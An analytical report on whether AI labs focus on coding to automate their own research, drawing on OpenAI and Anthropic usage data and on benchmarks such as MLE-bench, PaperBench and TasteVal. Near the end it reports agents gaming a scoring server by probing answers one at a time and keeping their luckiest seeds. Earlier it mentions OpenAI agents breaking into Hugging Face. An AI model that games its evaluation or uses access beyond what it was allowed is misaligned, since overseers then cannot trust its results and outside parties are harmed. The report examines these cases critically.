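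OpenAI was more specific with its employees. Eight days before the announcement, The Wall Street Journal reported on a staff meeting at which Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the company would drop some "side quests". She wanted to concentrate on coding and business customers, according to Inc.'s *OpenAI just killed Sora and it's all Anthropic's fault*. Palazzolo and Efrati write in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that employees had also complained that Sora was a drag on computing resources while Anthropic and Google were competing hard.

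OpenAI meant to use the freed chips for Spud, its next major model, and other priorities. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* quotes Altman telling staff that the company would soon have a model that could "really accelerate the economy". It adds that Spud might become the basis of a desktop "superapp" that would include OpenAI's coding agent. Sora's downloads, meanwhile, had fallen 45 percent by January. Closing Sora also ended an agreement for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, though Disney had not paid any money. OpenAI evidently had more valuable uses for the chips, and those its executives named were mostly commercial.

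Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a reason closer to research. In Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he says OpenAI has settled the debate over how far text models can go, and that they will lead to AGI. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have line of sight to AGI* quotes him calling Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from those models. A lab that wanted to automate its own research would have made the same choice, since text models write code and might run experiments, but a lab could also make it without such a plan.

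OpenAI's decision to close Sora therefore fits product competition best, though it is also compatible with research automation. OpenAI's deadline for an automated research intern was six months away at the time, and a better coding model would have helped to meet it, but that doesn't establish that the deadline influenced the closure. OpenAI may not have given up on video. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described the closure as part of a cut to "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity, while Google and xAI carried on with video. A plan to bring Sora back would make more sense if OpenAI had been short of chips than if it had decided to reserve them for models useful for research.

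### Training on AI research tasks

Training agents on a task that few people outside AI labs need would be more direct evidence that a lab wants to automate research. For example, a lab could build a reinforcement learning environment that gives an agent one hour on one chip and a program that trains a small model. The reward would be how much the agent's changes reduce the small model's error on data that model hasn't seen. A program can compute this, so simple machine-learning experiments can have verifiable rewards, as bug fixes do.

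These problems are much more expensive, though. If an agent makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, at an hour each, the experiments take 64,000 hours of chip time, on top of the cost of running the agent. If testing an ordinary bug fix takes a minute on a cheap processor, the same number of attempts needs about 1,070 hours. A lab that used the expensive problems on a large scale would give up a lot of practice on ordinary software, which most paying programmers care about more, and ease of learning couldn't explain that choice either.

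A participant in Toner and colleagues' workshop used AI tools to make a thousand training environments. This is weak evidence that labs choose to prioritize coding and machine-learning engineering, because he could have made environments for bookkeeping in the same way.

Researchers' work sessions are another possible source of training data. Suppose an agent proposes three experiments, and a researcher rejects two, changes the third and explains why. The record contains an expert's judgment about what is worth trying, which public code lacks. A model trained on many such records might learn some research taste, though it would also learn the researchers' mistakes. Brin's order to Gemini engineers presumably produces many such sessions, but neither The Decoder nor McNamee reports that Google trains on them.

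Of Google's known decisions, training on its private code comes closest to this kind of evidence, but the tasks in both accounts are long programming jobs rather than machine-learning experiments. Labs rarely publish a full list of what they train on, because rivals could copy it, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of the training uses AI research tasks. The lack of published research tasks is only weak evidence against the research-automation motive, since a lab that trained heavily on them would have good reason to keep them secret.

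### Tests as targets and danger checks

Labs are more open about their tests. In October 2024, OpenAI published MLE-bench, which gives agents 75 past competitions in machine-learning engineering. In April 2025, it published PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 AI papers. It also wrote a private test from 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. An agent gets the code and the records of what happened, and has to find the cause of each problem.

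These tests measure how much of the work an agent can already do, so a lab that hoped to automate its research would want them. A lab that feared automated research would also want them, as a warning before its models could improve themselves faster than people could follow. OpenAI's safety policy lists self-improvement among the dangers the company tracks, and the PaperBench paper proposes its test as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

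Suppose 95 percent of labs with a strong motive to automate research would run such tests, and 90 percent of labs without one would too, because their safety policies call for it. Someone who thought a lab had a 50 percent chance of having the motive should raise that to only about 51 percent after learning that it runs the tests. These figures are invented, but the tests are weak evidence of the motive whenever safety gives nearly every lab a reason to run them.

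A lab can use the same test for both marketing and safety. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs from public software projects. It also reported the test in the model's system card, among its checks for dangerous self-improvement, where a higher score is, at least in principle, a reason for more caution.

OpenAI's private test reveals somewhat more about its motives than the other tests do. Few customers need an agent that can explain why an OpenAI training run went wrong, so product competition is a poor explanation for the test. The test shows that OpenAI wants to know how well its models handle its own research problems, but it could be hoping that they do well or worrying that they will.

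How a lab uses a test during development would be better evidence. If its staff compare several versions of a training method and keep the one with the highest MLE-bench score, the test has become a target, whereas running it only on the finished model makes it mainly a danger check. This distinction can fail, because a careful safety team needs to know the most a model could do and might train a copy on similar tasks to find out. The lab would then be training a model for AI research to measure the danger, and only its later decisions about that copy and the next model would show whether it also wanted the skill.

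## What company records show about agents doing AI research

Few outsiders can see which tasks a lab trains its models on, but OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how their own staff use coding agents. Readers can use these figures to check whether the agents benefit a lab's own research, as the research-automation motive assumes, because agents can't help researchers who don't use them. The figures don't establish why a lab made its models good at coding.

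The labs decide what to publish, and hardly anyone can check it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

In January 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the median had passed $600 worth of use a day and the 90th percentile had passed $7,000. The company's November report valued October use at $2,400 a day for the median and $23,000 for the 90th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

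OpenAI calculates these amounts from the prices it charges outside customers and hasn't disclosed what it pays to run the agents. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day per researcher comes to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could have sold some of that capacity, so it evidently values the research use a good deal, but nobody outside the company knows how much customers would have bought.

Spending can also rise without any extra work, because a newer model may cost more per token or use more tokens on the same task. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that median spending stayed at roughly $150 to $165 a day into July and then climbed steeply to about $600. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the roughly fourfold increase may be partly due to the new model rather than to researchers handing over more work.

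OpenAI also adds up how long its agents run and compares the total with its researchers' working time. Before June, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, and in November they ran for 5.7. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce, so Fortune (2026) overstated the August figure by describing it as "more than three days of research output". An agent that spends four hours on an approach the researcher then throws away still adds half a workday to the total. Two agents running around the clock add six workdays each day, so even 5.7 doesn't require a large team of agents per person. OpenAI's "researchers" also include people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

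A single large project can distort a runtime figure even more. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran the whole time, that one result took about 110,000 eight-hour agent workdays. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, but Pistillo and colleagues also quote the company as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond.

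Some less impressive numbers from OpenAI are more convincing. Researchers now post fewer questions in the internal channel where they ask other teams for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved to another channel where people answer. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with failing experiments have seen attendance drop, and one has stopped holding them. Researchers would be unlikely to ask colleagues less often if the agents' answers were useless. But this evidence covers only troubleshooting, which is one part of the job.

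OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August the number per active experimenter reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents.

For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. The first answer implies that a team of ten would rather have six people with agents than ten without. Respondents would give up a smaller share of computing power than of headcount, which fits OpenAI's view that computing power also limits its progress. But these choices were hypothetical, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic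 risk report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. Anthropic's own poll of 130 research staff, whose median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, has the same weakness. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on that figure.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23 percent of delegated tasks without human intervention in March and 46 percent in October, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI explained in its September report that it uses an AI classifier to judge success and groups tasks by how long a person would probably need. It updated this method for the November comparison.

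Some of the tasks outside the 46 percent succeeded after a researcher intervened. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts any such tasks as failures when it treats an unaided success rate of 25 percent on one kind of task as a failure rate of 75 percent. According to the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention.

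OpenAI claims to have reached its research-intern target, which includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, even though the agents still can't finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. The claim is easier to understand because an intern works under direction, so OpenAI can count work that needed a correction or two.

The trend is harder to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of easy tasks and 14 percent of hard ones. If researchers give them 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones in March, about 23 succeed. By October the researchers have learned what agents are good at and give them 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. About 46 succeed, so the success rate has doubled even though the agents haven't improved. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this problem, since one three-hour task can be much harder than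 another.

OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may have contributed to the increase, but they probably don't explain all of it. The September report found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on. This suggests that they were becoming more ambitious, and harder tasks would have lowered the success rates. The agents have almost certainly improved, but the doubling isn't a reliable measure of how much.

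The September success rates also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 remain unclear, the published rate is 67 percent, but the true rate could be between 40 and 80 percent. It is usually clear whether a bug fix worked but often much less clear whether an agent proposed the right experiment, so these figures probably measure engineering better than research taste.

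Success also varies widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents working unaided succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models and delivering their answers to users). Monitoring is probably easier for them because much of it is watching measurements and recognizing familiar faults, whereas serving code has to be both correct and fast on particular chips.

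The 79 percent for monitoring large training runs may not show that OpenAI trained its models for research, even though this work has few outside buyers. Watching a training run resembles watching any other long-running program, so a good general coding agent might manage it without special training. The low rate for serving code is hard to explain by commercial motives alone, because better serving code could save OpenAI money whenever a customer uses a model. But the two estimates don't compare tasks of equal length or difficulty, and the work on serving code may be much harder.

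### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent. The share had passed 90 percent by November, according to the statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

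Together, these two figures imply that Claude has mostly added code rather than replaced what people wrote. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand, and now merges 800. People still write 160 of those lines if Claude writes 80 percent, or 80 if it writes 90 percent. These are averages, and individuals can differ widely from them. One employee told the company they hadn't written any code for about five months.

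Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Staff have little reason to inflate the number, since the company doesn't reward them for how much they write, but an agent can produce needlessly long code without anyone intending it. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and think it is now about as good, although employees don't all agree.

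Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gained a more reliable service, but it probably didn't save four years of labor, because it seems unlikely that it would have paid someone to spend that long on those bugs.

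Claude's share of the code is also becoming less useful as a measure. Once it has passed 90 percent, it can rise by less than ten more points, however much the agents improve. It also doesn't show who decided what the code should do, because Claude's code counts the same whether an engineer specified every detail or only asked for a faster training program.

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code sessions give a better idea of how much direction the agent needs. The company sorts sessions by difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems, where the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded on 76 percent of these in May 2026, up from about 26 percent six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about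 the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days.

Another copy of Claude judges these sessions. It counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. This test is reasonable for fixing crashes, because a job that keeps crashing is hard to miss. The test is weaker for experiments, where a hidden bug can make a good idea look bad. If neither the researcher nor the judge notices the bug, the session still counts as a success.

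A lenient judge would exaggerate the level of success more than the improvement. If it passed every real success but also 20 percent of failures throughout, the true success rate would have risen from about 8 to 70 percent, a larger gain than the published one. The judge would exaggerate the improvement only if newer models had become better at making failed work look successful. To cut the 50-point gain roughly in half, it would have had to go from passing no failures in late 2025 to passing half of them in May. Such a large change seems unlikely, though Anthropic also notes that changes in the workload can move the rates in the short term.

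### How much of the research Claude leads

A measure that covers all of AI R&D avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much of the work AI performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At level 4, AI "leads" and needs only a general request and supervision.

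Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at level 3, where Claude did large pieces under close human direction. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic weights tasks by how long people work on them, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

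Weighting by time keeps large amounts of quickly produced code from dominating the index, but it also gives little weight to important work that takes little time. Owen's interviews suggested that planning is such work. If choosing research directions takes 5 percent of the time, Claude could lead 95 percent of the work while people still chose every direction.

The rise from under 1 to 26 percent may also look more sudden than the underlying change. An agent that needs slightly less direction can move a whole category of work from level 3 to level 4, and if several large categories are just below level 4, one better model can move them all in the same month. The levels also have no sharp boundaries, and having a model rate its own maker's use of it adds another source of error.

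Anthropic's 26 percent and OpenAI's 46 percent are not comparable. Anthropic's figure is an estimated share of all its AI R&D, including work that people keep for themselves. OpenAI's figure is a success rate on only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the hard problems they keep don't lower it.

### Which parts of research agents do

Agents have taken over much more of the work in the middle of a research project than at its beginning. The table shows how the two companies divide the work.

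| Phase | What agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Very little of the high-level planning | Set priorities, and approve large training runs and releases |
| Design | Propose experiments, and lately contribute some ideas | Choose the problem and supply many of the ideas |
| Build | Write most of the code, though often with help | Say what the code is for, and review it |
| Run | Monitor training runs and repair faults | Decide whether to use a repair |
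| Analyze | Trace crashes and poor results to their causes | Judge which results to trust |
| Communicate | A growing amount at OpenAI | Decide which findings to act on |

OpenAI sorted the tokens that its coding agents write by phase of research. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. Every category grew through August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

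However, token counts are a poor measure of how much agents contribute to planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while a program may take thousands of tokens. Even if agents made every important decision at OpenAI, planning would be a small fraction of their output. OpenAI's statement that people still make those decisions is better evidence. Pistillo and colleagues, who want governments to treat the delegation of research to AI as urgent, also consider decision-making the least delegated part of the work.

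Researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They also discussed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people. An Anthropic employee similarly said that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them much faster than before.

But the division is already shifting. OpenAI's interviewees said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are recollections about a few selected ideas, and "helped generate" could mean anything from proposing a new method to running the analysis that led a person to it. Still, the interviewees shared credit with an agent even though they were the people most likely to want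 it for themselves.

Agents also do some of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. When the company ran it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents, which makes it a useful but limited addition to human review.

### When researchers began to rely on agents

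Most of the recorded use of agents by researchers came after the models became good at coding. If researchers had relied on agents earlier, their needs could have shaped the training directly. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, although chatbots could already write short pieces of code. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. At OpenAI, use was still modest in January 2026, months after the company advertised GPT-5 for its coding.

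The labs could still have trained models to code because they expected it to help with research later, as OpenAI's 2023 alignment program suggests. But before 2025 they mostly only hoped for gains to their own research, so the usage records don't show that these gains drove the early investment. Anthropic's internal use grew rapidly in the same year that it began selling Claude Code, so its research and commercial motives are particularly hard to separate.

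OpenAI's records also offer little support for the idea that it automated research mainly for safety. Work that the company classified as safety and alignment did grow by 77 percent from January through September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. But OpenAI linked this growth to new hires, to staff moving into safety work and to the aftermath of the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The work that followed the incident was a response to a problem with agents OpenAI had already built, so it doesn't explain why the company built them.

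A comparison within OpenAI gives somewhat more support to the idea that labs prioritize coding in order to automate research. The company says its researchers' use of coding agents has grown faster than other teams' use. If OpenAI had designed the agents purely for ordinary software work, its product engineers might have been expected to adopt them at least as quickly. But researchers may have had earlier access to the strongest models, or more computing power to run them.

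## What controlled tests show about engineering skill and research judgment

OpenAI's and Anthropic's success rates depend partly on which tasks their researchers delegate. A controlled test avoids this problem by giving every agent the same task, and people often attempt it too. Such tests can check the common view that AI models are strong at research engineering and weak at research taste. But most existing tests cover software engineering, and few cover coming up with research ideas or choosing among them, as Chan and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

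### Early tests of engineering

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering. On most of them, the agent can call a scoring function to get the exact score of its current solution, so it can make a change, check the score and keep whatever helps.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent gets the description and the data, works for up to 24 hours and submits its predictions, which a program ranks against those of the original human entrants. In a contest with more than a thousand teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top tenth. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9 percent of competitions with one attempt at each and 34.1 percent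 with eight. The agents did well where a familiar method worked but had trouble recovering from their own mistakes. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because many of the contests are old and the original entrants didn't have today's methods.

By February 2026, the top entry on OpenAI's leaderboard for the test had earned medals in 77.8 percent of the competitions. Its developers reported that it used leaked answers, which several competitions contain. In one, a data field reveals the outcome the agent is supposed to predict. The best entries without known leakage reached 61.3 percent, more than three times the first result. Part of the progress came from the software around the model, since o1-preview rose from about 17 to 22 percent when other developers built a different agent on it.

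*PaperBench*, which has agents reproduce the results of 20 AI papers, covers more of the research process. The agent has to write its own program without the original code. An AI judge marks the program against a checklist that one of the original paper's authors helped write. The 20 checklists have 8,316 items in total, so an agent can earn credit for correct code even if its final numbers are wrong. The best model in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent on average (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025).

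Starace and colleagues also compared OpenAI's o1 with people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. On three of the PaperBench papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 percent for o1. The model led in the early hours but improved little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. Starace and colleagues note that agents on RE-Bench had also led early and then fallen behind. So the first generation of agents could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't use extra time to improve it. Most of the models on PaperBench often stopped early, either treating the task as finished or treating a problem as unsolvable.

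These scores describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have become much more persistent since. CORE-Bench is similar to PaperBench but easier, since the agent gets the paper's code and only has to rerun it correctly. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

### Time horizons

METR now includes the RE-Bench problems in a larger set of tasks, which it uses to estimate how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If the curve gives an agent an 80 percent chance on one-hour tasks and a 50 percent chance on four-hour tasks,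 its 80 percent time horizon is one hour and its 50 percent horizon is four hours. These are the times people need for the tasks, and the agent may finish much sooner.

Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and it warned that few tasks in the collection were still too hard for the newest models. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. With so few hard tasks left, the results also depend more on how METR analyzes them. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those for earlier models changed less.

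The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are close to a lab's own work, and a program can grade every task. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of a lawyer's work. The people METR timed were also new to each task, like a contractor in the first week, so the horizon doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of an experienced lab engineer's work either. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when their work is graded as a whole and not only by automatic checks.

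The rise in time horizons also does not show that labs favored coding and machine-learning engineering. METR chose the tasks, and it reports similar growth in other fields, though from different starting levels.

### Making a training program faster

Anthropic has a test that is closer to a lab's daily work. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the same training run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

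If the original program took 52 minutes, Opus 4 would cut that to about 17 minutes, the skilled person to 13 and Mythos Preview to one. Because speedups multiply, an agent can make a program 52 times faster through a series of ordinary improvements, without one brilliant idea. Two changes that each double the speed make the program 4 times faster, and six make it 64 times faster.

Anthropic warns against taking the 52 at face value because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left. Experts have already worked extensively on the code that a lab uses for its largest training runs, so the same agent would probably gain far less there. The human figure is only the time a person needs to reach a factor of 4, and a person with several weeks might get much further. The comparison between models is more reliable because every model was tested with the same code and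 checks, and it shows an enormous gain within a year.

Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this part of research, which seems fair for optimizing a program with a fixed goal. But people decided that this program should run faster and defined what counted as correct. Running time is also an ideal verifiable reward, so the result is weak evidence about work that lacks such a clear measure.

### Choosing the next step

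To test judgment more directly, Anthropic used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it eventually recovered. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the proposal of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to the researcher's in 51 percent of cases, and that of Mythos Preview in April 2026 in 64 percent.

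Choosing moments when the researcher went wrong favors the model. Suppose a model and a researcher each pick a sound next step 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. At the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model would still pick a sound step 70 percent of the time, so it would win at least 70 percent of the comparisons without having better judgment. Mythos Preview could therefore win 64 percent and still have worse judgment than the researchers.

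Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 percent of the time. This sample has the opposite bias, against the models, because even an excellent model can hardly improve on a strong step. If both percentages held for all moments of their kind, a model would match the researchers overall only if detours made up about 68 percent of their decisions (0.68 × 64 + 0.32 × 20 is about 50), and skilled researchers surely don't go wrong that often.

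Another weakness is that the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody tried the model's proposal, which might have failed for an unforeseeable reason. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone because both figures come from the same 129 moments. But with so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points.

### TasteVal

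*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids the problem of untested proposals by running the experiments that a model chooses. Its eight research tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one task that they had left out of the set. In it, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is that model's average error across the languages, with each language weighted equally. The pool has about 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so one decision is how often to repeat the Zulu text.

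The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The model then designs the next experiment, and this continues until it has used 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits and had no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Because the coding agent is always the same, any advantage has to come mostly from choosing experiments and interpreting them.

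Jaffe and Sherburn express the advantage as a saving in computing time. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. They combine the tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 1/4 on another average out to 1. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary and computing. The comparison favors the experts in one respect, because it uses the best expert attempt on each task but averages over all of a model's attempts.

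The result is strong evidence against the idea that models can only carry out other people's experiments. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because a small difference in quality can change the multiplier greatly when a model and an expert finish close together. If the model finishes slightly ahead, having passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 2. If it finishes slightly behind, and the expert passed the model's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 0.5, a fourfold difference. This may be one reason the multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

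The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea halfway, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

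Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found that every component was already in the published literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72 percent combined known methods, 20 percent tuned a single known method and 8 percent changed the structure of a known method. Both people and models did well on these tasks by combining existing techniques sensibly, so TasteVal can't show which would be more inventive on a problem that required new ideas.

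### Agents on an open research problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for days. The problem is called weak-to-strong supervision, and it asks how well a weak model can teach a stronger one. It stands in for the difficulty people may have in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

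share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60 percent and the best possible score is 80, a student that reaches 70 has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent of what was available. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days. They designed their own experiments, shared findings in a forum and worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked many more hours and were free to invent methods, while the researchers were adjusting existing ones, but the agents still recovered almost everything.

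People supplied the problem and the scoring, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered nearly three times as much as the two researchers. Giving the agents a detailed workflow made them perform worse. They therefore needed some help choosing a direction, which is part of research taste, but hardly any help pursuing it.

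The agents also tried to cheat. They could submit answers to the scoring server without limit, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which were correct. Others tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. On math and coding problems the agents hadn't worked on, their best method recovered 94 percent and 47 percent of the gap, respectively, so the method was a real improvement. Their second-best method, however, made the coding results worse.

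The success didn't clearly carry over to a production model. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' better methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea and suspect their setup was too simple, so this is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail on large models in general. But the agents developed their ideas on two small models, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

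Anthropic had more success with a follow-up in August 2026, in which Claude tried to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in other models, such as deception and flattery. The methods it found also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practiced on, so the failure to transfer in April was not a general limit. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

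The follow-up also compared Claude with 28 human safety researchers. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the distance on average, and the researchers closed 20 percent. But Claude could test and revise its methods, making more than 150 attempts in one run, while each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not improve it after seeing a result. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Much of its average advantage probably came from being able to try again.

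Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste, because agents may eventually find what a researcher with better judgment would have tried early on. Whether this works depends on the cost of a trial. If one idea in 50 succeeds and a trial costs $100, trying ideas without judgment costs about $5,000 per success, which most labs would accept. At $1 million per trial, each success costs about $50 million, and a researcher who could raise the success rate to one in ten would save $40 million. In the weak-to-strong project, each training run took less than two hours on a small model, but good judgment is worth much more near the frontier, where labs have to confirm an idea at larger and larger sizes.

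### Judgment without a score

TasteVal and the weak-to-strong project both show models choosing good experiments, sometimes better than experts did, so describing models as strong engineers with little research taste is now too simple. In both cases, however, the model learned within hours how well each idea had worked, from a score that somebody else had designed.

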